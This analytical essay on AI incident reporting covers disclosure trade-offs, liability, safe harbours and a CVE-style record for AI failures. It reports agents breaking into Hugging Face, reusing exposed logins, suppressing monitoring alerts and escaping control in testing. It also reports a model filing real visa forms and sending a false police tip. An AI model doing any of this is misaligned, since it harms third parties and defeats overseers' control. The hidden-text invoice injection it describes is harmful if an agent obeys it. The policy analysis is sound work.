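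A rough calculation combines the two effects. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks per day by *a* and divides the time to a fix by *p*. The total number of attacks before the fix is then *a*/*p* times what it would have been, so publication reduces attacks if *a* is smaller than *p*. Take an invented flaw that draws two attacks a day and would take 100 days to fix in secret, for a total of 200. If publication doubles the daily attacks and cuts the wait to 40 days, the total is 4 × 40 = 160. (This leaves out attacks on people who are slow to install the fix.)

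### AI flaws without a quick fix

The result changes if nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because pressure on developers then achieves little. Suppose a jailbreak works on every company's model and will keep working for 100 days whatever the companies do. Then *p* is 1, and publishing the prompt raises the total from 200 attacks to 400.

However, users can sometimes protect themselves without a patch. The wholesaler, for example, could have required a person to approve every change of bank details. A public report could describe the weakness and this precaution but leave out the exact text used in the attack, which vendors could receive privately.

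Some AI flaws are safer to publish than ordinary software flaws. When a company repairs a service on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, so attackers can't exploit people who are slow to update. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, became public only after Microsoft had repaired it, though other companies' assistants may still have had similar weaknesses.

Publishing is even easier to justify when a failure involved no attacker. A developer that reads about OpenAI's impossible test questions can check its own tests, while a criminal learns almost nothing from them. The main obstacles to publishing these reports are legal and commercial.

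### How candour becomes evidence

McGregor argued in June 2026 that companies are the best placed to record AI incidents and have the most to fear from doing so. The argument has four steps:

1. To win damages, an injured customer must prove harm and connect it to something the company did or sold.
2. An incident report describes who suffered harm and what caused it.
3. If the customer sues, the customer's lawyers can obtain the report through legal discovery.
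4. A frank report can therefore supply proof that the customer would otherwise lack.

Suppose an engineer at the invoice agent's vendor writes in a report on the theft, "We discussed separating attachments from instructions in January and put it off." This is the most useful sentence in the report for anyone trying to improve how the vendor works, and also for the wholesaler's lawyer, who can use it to show that the vendor knew about the danger. Hoefer makes the same point about regulators and prosecutors, who also want to establish what a company knew and when.

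The vendor could ask its lawyers to run the investigation, since confidential legal advice is generally exempt from discovery. But that protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and it gives the vendor another reason not to share the report.

McGregor's main example of the growing legal risk is a March 2026 verdict in a trial over social media addiction. The jury found Meta and Google liable and ordered them to pay damages. About 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the result. The verdict matters to AI companies because it suggests that juries will treat a digital service as a product that can be defective, as plaintiffs suing OpenAI over ChatGPT want them to. However, the case wasn't about incident reports, and a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts.

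McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. The invoice vendor's programmers might receive the instruction "treat all attachments as untrusted" without learning about the incident that prompted it. That would improve the vendor's product, but the other vendors and the wholesaler would learn nothing.

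### What followed OpenAI's disclosures

On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states sent the company a letter listing the records it had to preserve. The letter quoted OpenAI's post to identify several of these records, including its statement that models had used exposed login details on other services. It also covered all internal reviews of the break-in and any concerns staff had raised about safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep the records, so a company in this position can't simply delete its frank reports.

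Later in August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). When California sued in November, it again drew on what OpenAI had published. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had found.

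If so, other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But California also objects to what OpenAI kept back. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

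Publishing all 80 cases might have given the state more failures to sue over, but it would have weakened the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's demands for profits and for control over how OpenAI tests its models are a much greater threat to the company.

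### Whether reporting can reduce the legal risk

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national AI incident database, thinks a well-designed reporting system would make lawsuits less dangerous for companies. She told Bloomberg Government that a company that took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements would have documented proof of its diligence.

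This is plausible for negligence claims, which depend on whether the company took reasonable care. The record is less helpful in product liability cases where the court asks whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. It also helps a company only if the company acted on what it read. If the invoice vendor had received a warning about hidden text in February and ignored it, its membership of the reporting system would strengthen the wholesaler's case.

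Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that broad reporting mandates would produce much of value. He expects them to burden developers and collect unnecessary information, and would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also thinks a reporting proposal that opened companies to lawsuits would be unlikely to become law.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, takes a similar view in a May 2026 issue brief. It warns that broad definitions could bury serious reports among minor ones, and wants near-misses to be reported mainly through voluntary channels. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping mandatory reporting narrow. GovAI, by contrast, recommends mandatory reporting of near-misses.

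Thierer and the Forum are right that a regulator can be overwhelmed. But the definition in California's law was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Jeanmarie suggests a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose to report near-misses and operational failures. The mandatory list probably wouldn't have covered the break-in either. A better compromise might be to require brief notices of all significant control incidents and full reports only of the worst.

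A careful company also has a reason to want its competitors to report. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. Voluntary reporting won't solve this problem if the least responsible companies don't take part.

### Trade secrets, privacy and competition law

Trade secrets lose their value, and usually their legal protection, once they are public. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer could make the same objection to publishing an incident report that traces a failure to its training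 methods, though the California law doesn't cover incidents.

Removing the company's name, as NASA does with aviation reports, doesn't help if the technical explanation is the secret. But many useful explanations reveal little of commercial value. OpenAI could tell its competitors that its agents shared a server and that staff misjudged an alarm without revealing how it trains its models. The secrecy objection is stronger for the deeper investigations that METR wants, which would try to link misbehaviour to particular training runs. An independent investigator could see the confidential material and publish only the conclusions.

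Users' privacy is a separate problem, because an agent's transcript may contain its owner's emails, invoices or medical questions. A leak of less revealing data can still lead to a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a case filed after hackers obtained thousands of users' names, email addresses, locations and other account details. A central store of complete transcripts would be a more attractive target for hackers.

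Deleting names may not be enough to hide the wholesaler's identity, since its customers could recognise it from its products and suppliers. Deleting transcripts early would also protect privacy, but investigators need companies to keep them. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, so that a company doesn't have to weigh privacy against investigators' needs on its own. A public report seldom needs to include the original messages. It can describe a supplier's invoice as containing hidden text without naming the supplier.

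Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Developers that meet to discuss a dangerous failure could easily move on to discussing release dates or prices, or agree to hold back a product. The 2015 cybersecurity law lets competitors exchange information about attacks, but its definitions may not cover an agent's escape from a test environment without an attacker's help.

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to solve this by contract. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum says it designed the agreement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

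It also reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but the brief gives no examples that an outsider could check. Only six companies have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two hundred vendors of invoice agents are not included, although a flaw in one member's model may expose them more than it exposes the other five members.

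### Three developers and a safe harbour

An invented example shows why even a legally permitted exchange can fail. Three developers have each had one incident. Publishing a full account costs a developer $6 million, of which $1 million is staff time and $5 million is extra legal exposure. Each of the other two gains $4 million by reading it. Each developer also expects $2 million in fines over its own incident, whether or not it publishes.

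The table shows one developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with a world where nobody publishes.

| How many of the others publish | It stays silent | It publishes without protection | It publishes, and nobody can use the report in court | It publishes with that protection, and the state waives its fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | −1 | +1 |
| One | +4 | −2 | +3 | +5 |
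| Both | +8 | +2 | +7 | +9 |

Without protection, each of the three would gain $2 million if they all published. But each is $6 million better off staying silent, whatever the others do, so none of them publishes.

A safe harbour that removes only the extra legal exposure narrows the gap to $1 million, because the developer still pays for the staff time and still gets the others' reports free. Waiving the fine as well, as aviation's reporting system does, makes publishing the better choice in every row.

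Another way to close the gap is a bond, suggested by IAPS, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. With a $2 million bond, a developer would be $1 million better off publishing under the narrower protection than staying silent. A club could instead let only contributors read the reports. Under the same protection, a developer would gain by joining as long as at least one other did, but nobody outside the club would learn from the reports.

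The example assumes everyone knows that each developer has had an incident. In reality, a developer can claim it had none, so a bond or penalty works only if someone can check that claim. The size of the fine also matters, and a waiver is worth little to a company that expects regulators never to discover the incident.

### What a safe harbour would cost victims

The think tank GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. It also wants independent investigations of serious events and checks that developers have fixed the causes. IAPS proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

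Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a voluntary national reporting hub at NIST. Under the plan in Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could all file reports. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and filers could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Congress would guarantee confidentiality and protect employees from retaliation. NIST seems a sensible choice because it doesn't regulate AI companies and works closely with them. Robusto also cites the NVD as evidence of NIST's experience, but the NVD mostly analyses records that are already public. Running a confidential system would be new to NIST, which has struggled to keep up with its work on the NVD.

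Critics fear that such schemes would let companies escape punishment and deprive victims of evidence. How far they would do so depends on what the law protects. For example, if the invoice vendor files a report and the wholesaler then sues for its $18,400, whether the wholesaler can use the report as evidence could depend on whether the law protects it.

| Protection for the vendor | What the wholesaler can still do |
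|---|---|
| The report is confidential | Demand it through legal discovery |
| Nobody can obtain or use the report in court | Demand the original logs and emails, question staff, and sue |
| The state waives its own penalties | Sue for the full loss |
| Nobody can claim damages for the incident | Nothing, unless its insurer pays |

Only the last protection removes the wholesaler's claim completely. None of the proposals above clearly calls for it, and it is not necessary for learning. The vendor already feared having to pay $18,400 before it wrote the report. Writing the report added the fear that its own explanation would be used against it, and a safe harbour can address that added fear without shielding the vendor from the claim.

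Even the second protection could hurt victims of AI failures more than it hurts victims of plane crashes. Government investigators publish their own findings after a crash, but the company's report may be the only intelligible explanation of an AI failure. A right to the original records is less useful when there are millions of transcripts and only the developer has the tools to search them. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations is therefore an important complement to its safe harbour, because an investigator could give victims an account of the facts that doesn't depend on the company's protected report.

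A confidential report can also leave victims unaware that they have a claim. If Anthropic could have met its obligations by reporting confidentially to a federal agency, Philadelphia police might never have learned of the false tip. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting only companies that notify the people affected and keep the underlying records. They could also exclude deliberate wrongdoing and the most serious harm from protection, as aviation's system excludes crimes and accidents.

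Wei and Heim suggest separating the two aims. Employees and companies could report to a voluntary system designed for learning, while the public could report to a separate one that triggers official audits. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could then complain to a regulator even if the vendor had already filed a confidential report. The regulator would have to use the bookkeeper's evidence and gather its own, which would take longer than reading the vendor's report but would not discourage other vendors from reporting.

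McGregor proposes that governments start with AI security incidents, because they already know how to collect security data and companies are less likely to object. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security would cover the theft from the wholesaler, but probably not a hiring tool that marks down women. A woman's claim against the employer, like many claims over AI, would still depend on records that the employer and the tool's vendor have an incentive to keep short.

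## What an AI counterpart to CVE would need

Safe harbours and penalties can persuade a company to file a report, but there also needs to be a useful database to file it in. Today a developer, a victim and a journalist can each describe the same AI failure in a different database, and nobody can easily match the entries. Security companies had the same problem with NFS flaws in the 1990s, and CVE addressed it by giving each flaw a number and a short description.

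CVE's numbering worked for EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw, and nothing about AI stops many organisations from sharing the job of assigning numbers. Other parts of CVE rely on things that AI systems often lack, such as a patch or a version number that users can see. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that applying existing cybersecurity methods to AI security reporting is "doomed to fail", which is too pessimistic about the numbering and the sharing of that work.

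### CVE part by part

| Part of CVE | How it works for software | What goes wrong with AI | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One bug that a vendor can fix separately | Nearly every model shares some weaknesses, and one weakness can cause thousands of events | An event, linked to a shared entry for that pattern of failure |
| Name of the affected system | Vendor, product and version | Developers change models behind an unchanged product name | A build number that users can see and that every log contains |
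| Reproduction | The same steps usually give the same result | Outputs vary, and outsiders may have no access to the model | A failure rate over a stated number of runs, with the settings |
| Responsible party | The vendor whose code needs fixing | Model, agent software, tools and test environment may belong to different companies | One record that gives each company's role and response |
| Severity score | CVSS, based on properties of the flaw | The harm depends heavily on where people use the system | Separate scores for harm done and for possible harm in a stated use |
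| Fix | A corrected version | Retraining may only make the failure rarer | A dated list of measures, with the results of retests |
| Numbering authorities | More than 500 CNAs, many of them vendors | No comparable network exists, and developers may not want to number their own failures | Existing databases with their own prefixes, and an authority of last resort |

An AI counterpart would need a different unit of record from CVE's because some attacks work on almost any model. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of altering an input to change a model's output. This works on very different kinds of AI, so a list of the models with this weakness would include nearly all of them. Bieringer and colleagues prefer to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since nobody can test every possible input and defenders need to know where to start.

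This makes the number of reports a problem, because a software bug is one item however many people exploit it, while an attack on a model can take a new form with each query. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports that are easy to file but contain much more detail than a CVE Record. They propose reusing documents that developers already write, such as model cards, in machine-readable form. That should work for a large developer, but less well for the invented wholesaler's bookkeeper, who has no such documents.

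Severity is difficult to score because it depends on how a model is used. Bieringer and colleagues point out that confusing red with green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A single score for a vision model used in both would be wrong for at least one of them.

Naming the system looks easier, because developers know what they are running even when nobody else does. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI hadn't released. A form that asked for a product name would not have worked well for the unreleased model. An arbitrary build number would identify it without revealing anything about how OpenAI trained it.

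A committee could settle most of these questions by agreement, as the CVE Program did with its counting rules. Reproduction, responsibility and fixes are harder because they depend on things nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, another tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the tester would need 299 runs. Someone who saw no failure in 20 runs would have learned very little, since a 1% failure has an 82% chance of not appearing in that many runs.

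A tester trying to reproduce a failure also needs the same AI system that produced it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For serious incidents, they want developers to give investigators secure access to the model. Repeating an agent's failure may also require a copy of the outside systems the agent acted on, because rerunning a test such as Anthropic's visa test on the live internet might file more visa applications.

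Bieringer and colleagues suggest a way for developers to share information about flaws in models they keep private. For example, if a certain string of text makes a private model repeat its training data, the developer could demonstrate the same mechanism on a public model, and an independent body could confirm that the two failures match. Other developers could then test their own models. The method only works if the developer has correctly identified the cause, which may be impossible. They also reviewed nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, and three contained cases that others could reproduce.

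### Responsibility when several companies are involved

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that each involved three organisations. Anthropic was responsible for the model, the testing partner ran the environment, and the victim presumably had some weakness to repair. CVE could number the victims' software bugs, but its rules would not produce the single record of the whole event that another developer would want to read.

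Companies may also leave the job to each other. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that staff often assume another team is responsible for security, and expect AI to make this worse because faults are so hard to trace. A fault could be in the training data, a model that someone else supplied, or the code around the model. They recommend an *AI bill of materials*, an inventory of the data, models and software in a system, so that a warning about one component can reach everyone who uses it.

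Besides an inventory, the system would need a rule for who reports an incident. The simplest rule would be that whoever discovers the incident opens the record and the other companies involved add to it. To make this acceptable to the companies' lawyers, the record should describe roles ("operated the test environment") and leave blame to the courts. If companies dispute their roles, a neutral coordinator could publish both accounts, much as a CVE Record can carry a "disputed" tag.

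### Fixes that may not last

Bieringer and colleagues doubt that coordinated disclosure works when there is no reliable repair, because attackers often find a way past each new defence. They propose *disclosure datasets*, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can use them to strengthen their next models.

Publishing jailbreaks in batches would save a lot of work, since developers wouldn't have to negotiate over every reworded one. But it would also delay warnings, and a published batch would be a convenient collection of attacks on older models that people run on their own computers and never update. Sharing the inputs privately with developers and publishing only a description would be safer.

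A record should not call a fault "fixed" unless the fault is in ordinary code. If a tester sees no failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A customer who reads "no failures in 300 runs of build 7" can infer that the rate is probably below 1%, which may still be too high for an agent that pays thousands of invoices a month.

### A specimen record for the visa applications

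The 20 visa applications are a good test of such a record because they involved a changing model, an outside victim and no attacker. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the number of applications and the type of visa. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that practice environments had failed to load. The causal fields in the draft below follow Ezell and colleagues in separating system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

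| Field | Draft entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One record, with the May and August filings as linked events | Numbering authority |
| Type | Unintended action by an agent; no attacker reported | Public sources |
| Dates | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August; noticed in late September; officials told in early October | Public sources; developer's logs for exact times |
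| System | A Claude model in an internal evaluation | Public sources; developer for the build, settings and tools |
| Affected party | US State Department | Public sources |
| Effect | 20 incomplete nonimmigrant visa applications, none processed when found | Public sources; State Department for any cost to its staff |
| System factors | To be completed: training, standing instructions, software around the model | Developer's documentation and change logs |
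| Contextual factors | Practice pages failed to load; the live site was within reach | Public sources in outline; developer's logs for the exact task and error messages |
| Cognitive errors | To be completed | Developer's logs of the model's reasoning and actions |
| Failure rate | 20 applications; number of runs to be added | Developer's logs |
| Severity | "Minimal real-world impact", according to Anthropic | Developer; outside reviewer for an independent score |
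| Fix | Less live web access during evaluations; more oversight | Public sources in outline; developer for details; outside tester for results |

Public sources cover most of what happened but give very little information about why it happened. They also supply the affected party, a field that Anthropic left blank. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times article that identified it as the State Department.

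Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use these terms to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. In the visa case, the model may have missed signs that the website was real, or processed them but still treated the site as another practice copy. It may also have identified the site as real and decided to submit the forms anyway, or meant to save a draft and submitted it by mistake. A clearer warning on the practice pages might prevent the first error but would not stop a model that knowingly submits real forms.

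An investigator choosing among these explanations would need the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Even that may not be enough, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

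Existing public records usually fall well short of this. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the OECD monitor's AI-written entry on earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models, attributes them to misconfigured test environments. This contextual factor explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they went on to break into them.

The fix field is one example of why precise wording matters. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations, while *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) says it restricted "some types" of access. *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the White House demanded corrective action as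 well as reports, so an official checking whether Anthropic had complied would need to know which account was right.

The record also depends on how long a company keeps its logs. Anthropic found the May application about four months later. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to store none. If a customer's agent had filed the application under either arrangement, the log might have been gone by September. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions.

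### CSET's three kinds of report

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the broadest proposed design in a March 2024 paper by Dixon and Frase. The design combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting with several shared institutions. Governments and private groups have since created parts of it, though not necessarily because of the paper.

| Recommendation of 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
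|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | In force in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027; no general federal duty |
| Voluntary reporting | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing and FLARE-AI's common form; federal guidance on control incidents |
| Citizen reporting | The AIID and AIAAIC; California's portal also accepts reports from the public |
| Standard classification | The OECD published a common framework in 2025, but companies don't have to use it |
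| Independent investigation agency | None; members of Congress have proposed a body for hacks carried out by AI |
| Automated data collection | The OECD's monitor gathers news; developers search their own transcripts |

The existing reporting schemes need to be connected. Dixon and Frase warned that separate state and industry rules would produce data that nobody could combine, as had happened in American health care. Their 2025 follow-up, *AI Incidents*, therefore set out standard contents for mandatory reports and suggested that voluntary and citizen reports draw on them too. Legislators have since created reporting duties without agreeing on what reports should contain. California's form need only include a short statement of what happened, while the EU's Code of Practice asks for a root cause analysis.

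### GovAI's repairs to the reporting laws

GovAI's September 2026 brief examines why existing laws failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. It focuses on the largest developers, so it would do less than CSET's design for someone rejected by a hiring tool. But its recommendations would help with the hardest rows of the specimen record. Data retention rules would preserve the logs, which independent investigators could use to fill in the causes. Extending the reporting duty to near-misses and to training, evaluation and internal use would ensure that someone opened a record for events like the visa applications.

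GovAI also wants more reliable *agent attribution*, meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent and whoever runs it. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. The Philadelphia police had even less information about the source of the false tip they received. IANS reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent it, left the name and contact fields blank.

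Developers could make their agents attach a signed label to every web request. The label would have identified the sender of the police tip. An agent that had escaped its controls might omit the label, so developers would also need to log traffic at a point the agent can't alter. Neither measure would work against a criminal running a modified model at home.

### Covering open models and ordinary agents

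In a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang say they think regulation should extend beyond the largest developers. New York decides whom to regulate partly by the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By that standard, the hypothetical wholesaler's agent is a serious concern because it can change bank details and send money, even though its vendor has never trained a large model.

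Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain, from the developer to the business that deploys an agent, because developers can't always see what happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of people using agents strengthens their case. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, quickly passed four million users.

Applying New York's 72-hour rule to every small business that uses an AI agent would be unreasonable and would probably produce many bad reports. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting, along with strong standards for conflicts of interest. A workable version might require reports only from companies that sell agents with power over money, health or physical equipment, and offer those companies' customers a short voluntary form. For a modified open model, the form would need to identify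 both the original and the altered version. Bieringer and colleagues mention Llama models adapted for medicine, where a failure could come from either version.

### Joining the databases that already exist

Governments could connect the existing databases instead of building a single new one. McGregor (2026) argued for this in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* at NIST's May workshop, saying that AI can do too many things for one organisation to track all its failures. (The number in the title is how many reports the AIID held at the time.) His slides listed organisations in several categories, including about 23 in incident reporting, 19 ISACs, 16 in threat intelligence, 7 in AI and algorithmic incidents and 5 running vulnerability databases. All the listed categories add up to about 108, and the list was incomplete.

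Translating directly between 108 collections would take 5,778 separate mappings, while mapping each collection to one shared format would take 108. Mann and Christey proposed a common list for the same reason. The obvious candidate for a shared format is the framework in the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lets countries use the same basic fields while keeping their own policies. It still needs work, because Bieringer and colleagues found that none of its 29 fields covers attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness.

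"Federated" can mislead because it is used in two senses. Dixon and Frase use it for a framework that one government body prescribes and others adapt, while McGregor uses it for independent organisations that choose to share. A common format doesn't remove the good reasons companies and ISACs have to keep their files closed.

A more modest federation could begin by sharing only identifiers. Each database would keep its own records, and a shared index would list which identifiers refer to the same event. An ISAC could confirm that it held a report on an incident without revealing the contents. Someone would still have to decide which entries match, but the software that Russo and colleagues tested on the AIID could suggest possible matches.

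### Whether to begin with security

McGregor advises governments to collect AI security incidents first, partly because companies are less likely to object. In the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, McGregor and Kathrin Grosse add the practical argument that security staff need to know how many attackers are aware of a weakness before they can decide whether to warn everyone or keep quiet until there is a fix. That question doesn't apply when a robot injures someone by accident. Using one form for both kinds of event would annoy security specialists and put off everyone else.

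The objection to starting with security is that it leaves out most of the people AI harms. McGregor and Grosse's own examples of incidents in which nobody attacked the system include a traffic camera that misread text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, so that British officials fined somebody else. They also include an Alexa device that recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old and a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide.

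A security-first list could also miss the cases that made reporting urgent in 2026. McGregor's slides distinguish events in which AI is the target, deliberate misuse, and accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were the attackers, and nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face could report a conventional cyberattack, but OpenAI's part in the incident, including the impossible test questions, would count as an accident, as would the visa applications.

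McGregor presents security as a starting point and expects governments to collect reports of other harms later. That may take a long time. CVE has remained a list of security vulnerabilities for 27 years, and its members still disagree about jailbreaks. But a government that insisted on collecting every kind of harm from the start might end up with no system, because the companies with the most to lose would fight it.

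The best compromise is probably to start with security incidents and control incidents together. Control incidents already have a federal definition, and the same security teams usually investigate both. McGregor also points out in the slides that governments use a great deal of AI themselves, which gives them their own reason to collect accident reports. They could require public agencies to report harm from the systems they use, such as a camera that fines the wrong driver, without waiting for Congress to settle private companies' liability. If all these records used one numbering format, other harms could be added later without a new system.

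### Who would host it and who would pay

Bieringer and colleagues want an independent organisation to receive the reports, check reproductions and control researchers' access to sensitive data. They reject a national agency, and their revised paper cites CVE's funding scare of April 2025 as the reason. They also reject insurance companies, which have an interest in the data. They recommend regular audits to build trust but don't say who should fund the organisation.

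None of the existing hosts is ideal. The AIID has editors and eight years of experience, but Dixon and Frase described the AI incident databases as dependent on volunteers and private donations. NIST has government funding, but its vulnerability database has a backlog. The Frontier Model Forum's members could easily pay, but those members are all AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, also found that the details of how the Forum's sharing agreement works in practice were unclear.

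Different organisations could do different parts of the job. An index of incident numbers contains no confidential information and costs little, so the operators of existing databases could run it together under a neutral board, with copies in several countries. An independent body with a legal mandate would be better suited to holding transcripts and confidential reports, which need secure storage and people who can analyse them. Regulators would keep their own reports and add the shared number, so researchers could see when California and the EU had both received a report on the same event.

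A levy on large developers would be the fairest way to pay for the confidential work, because they create much of the risk and would learn the most from one another's reports. NASA processes about 126,000 aviation reports a year for roughly $3 million. Six companies splitting that equally would each pay $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold of $500 million. Investigating an AI agent's failure will cost far more than reading a pilot's account, so the total could be many times higher. Legislators should set the levy, since an organisation that relied on voluntary contributions might hesitate to investigate the companies that funded it.
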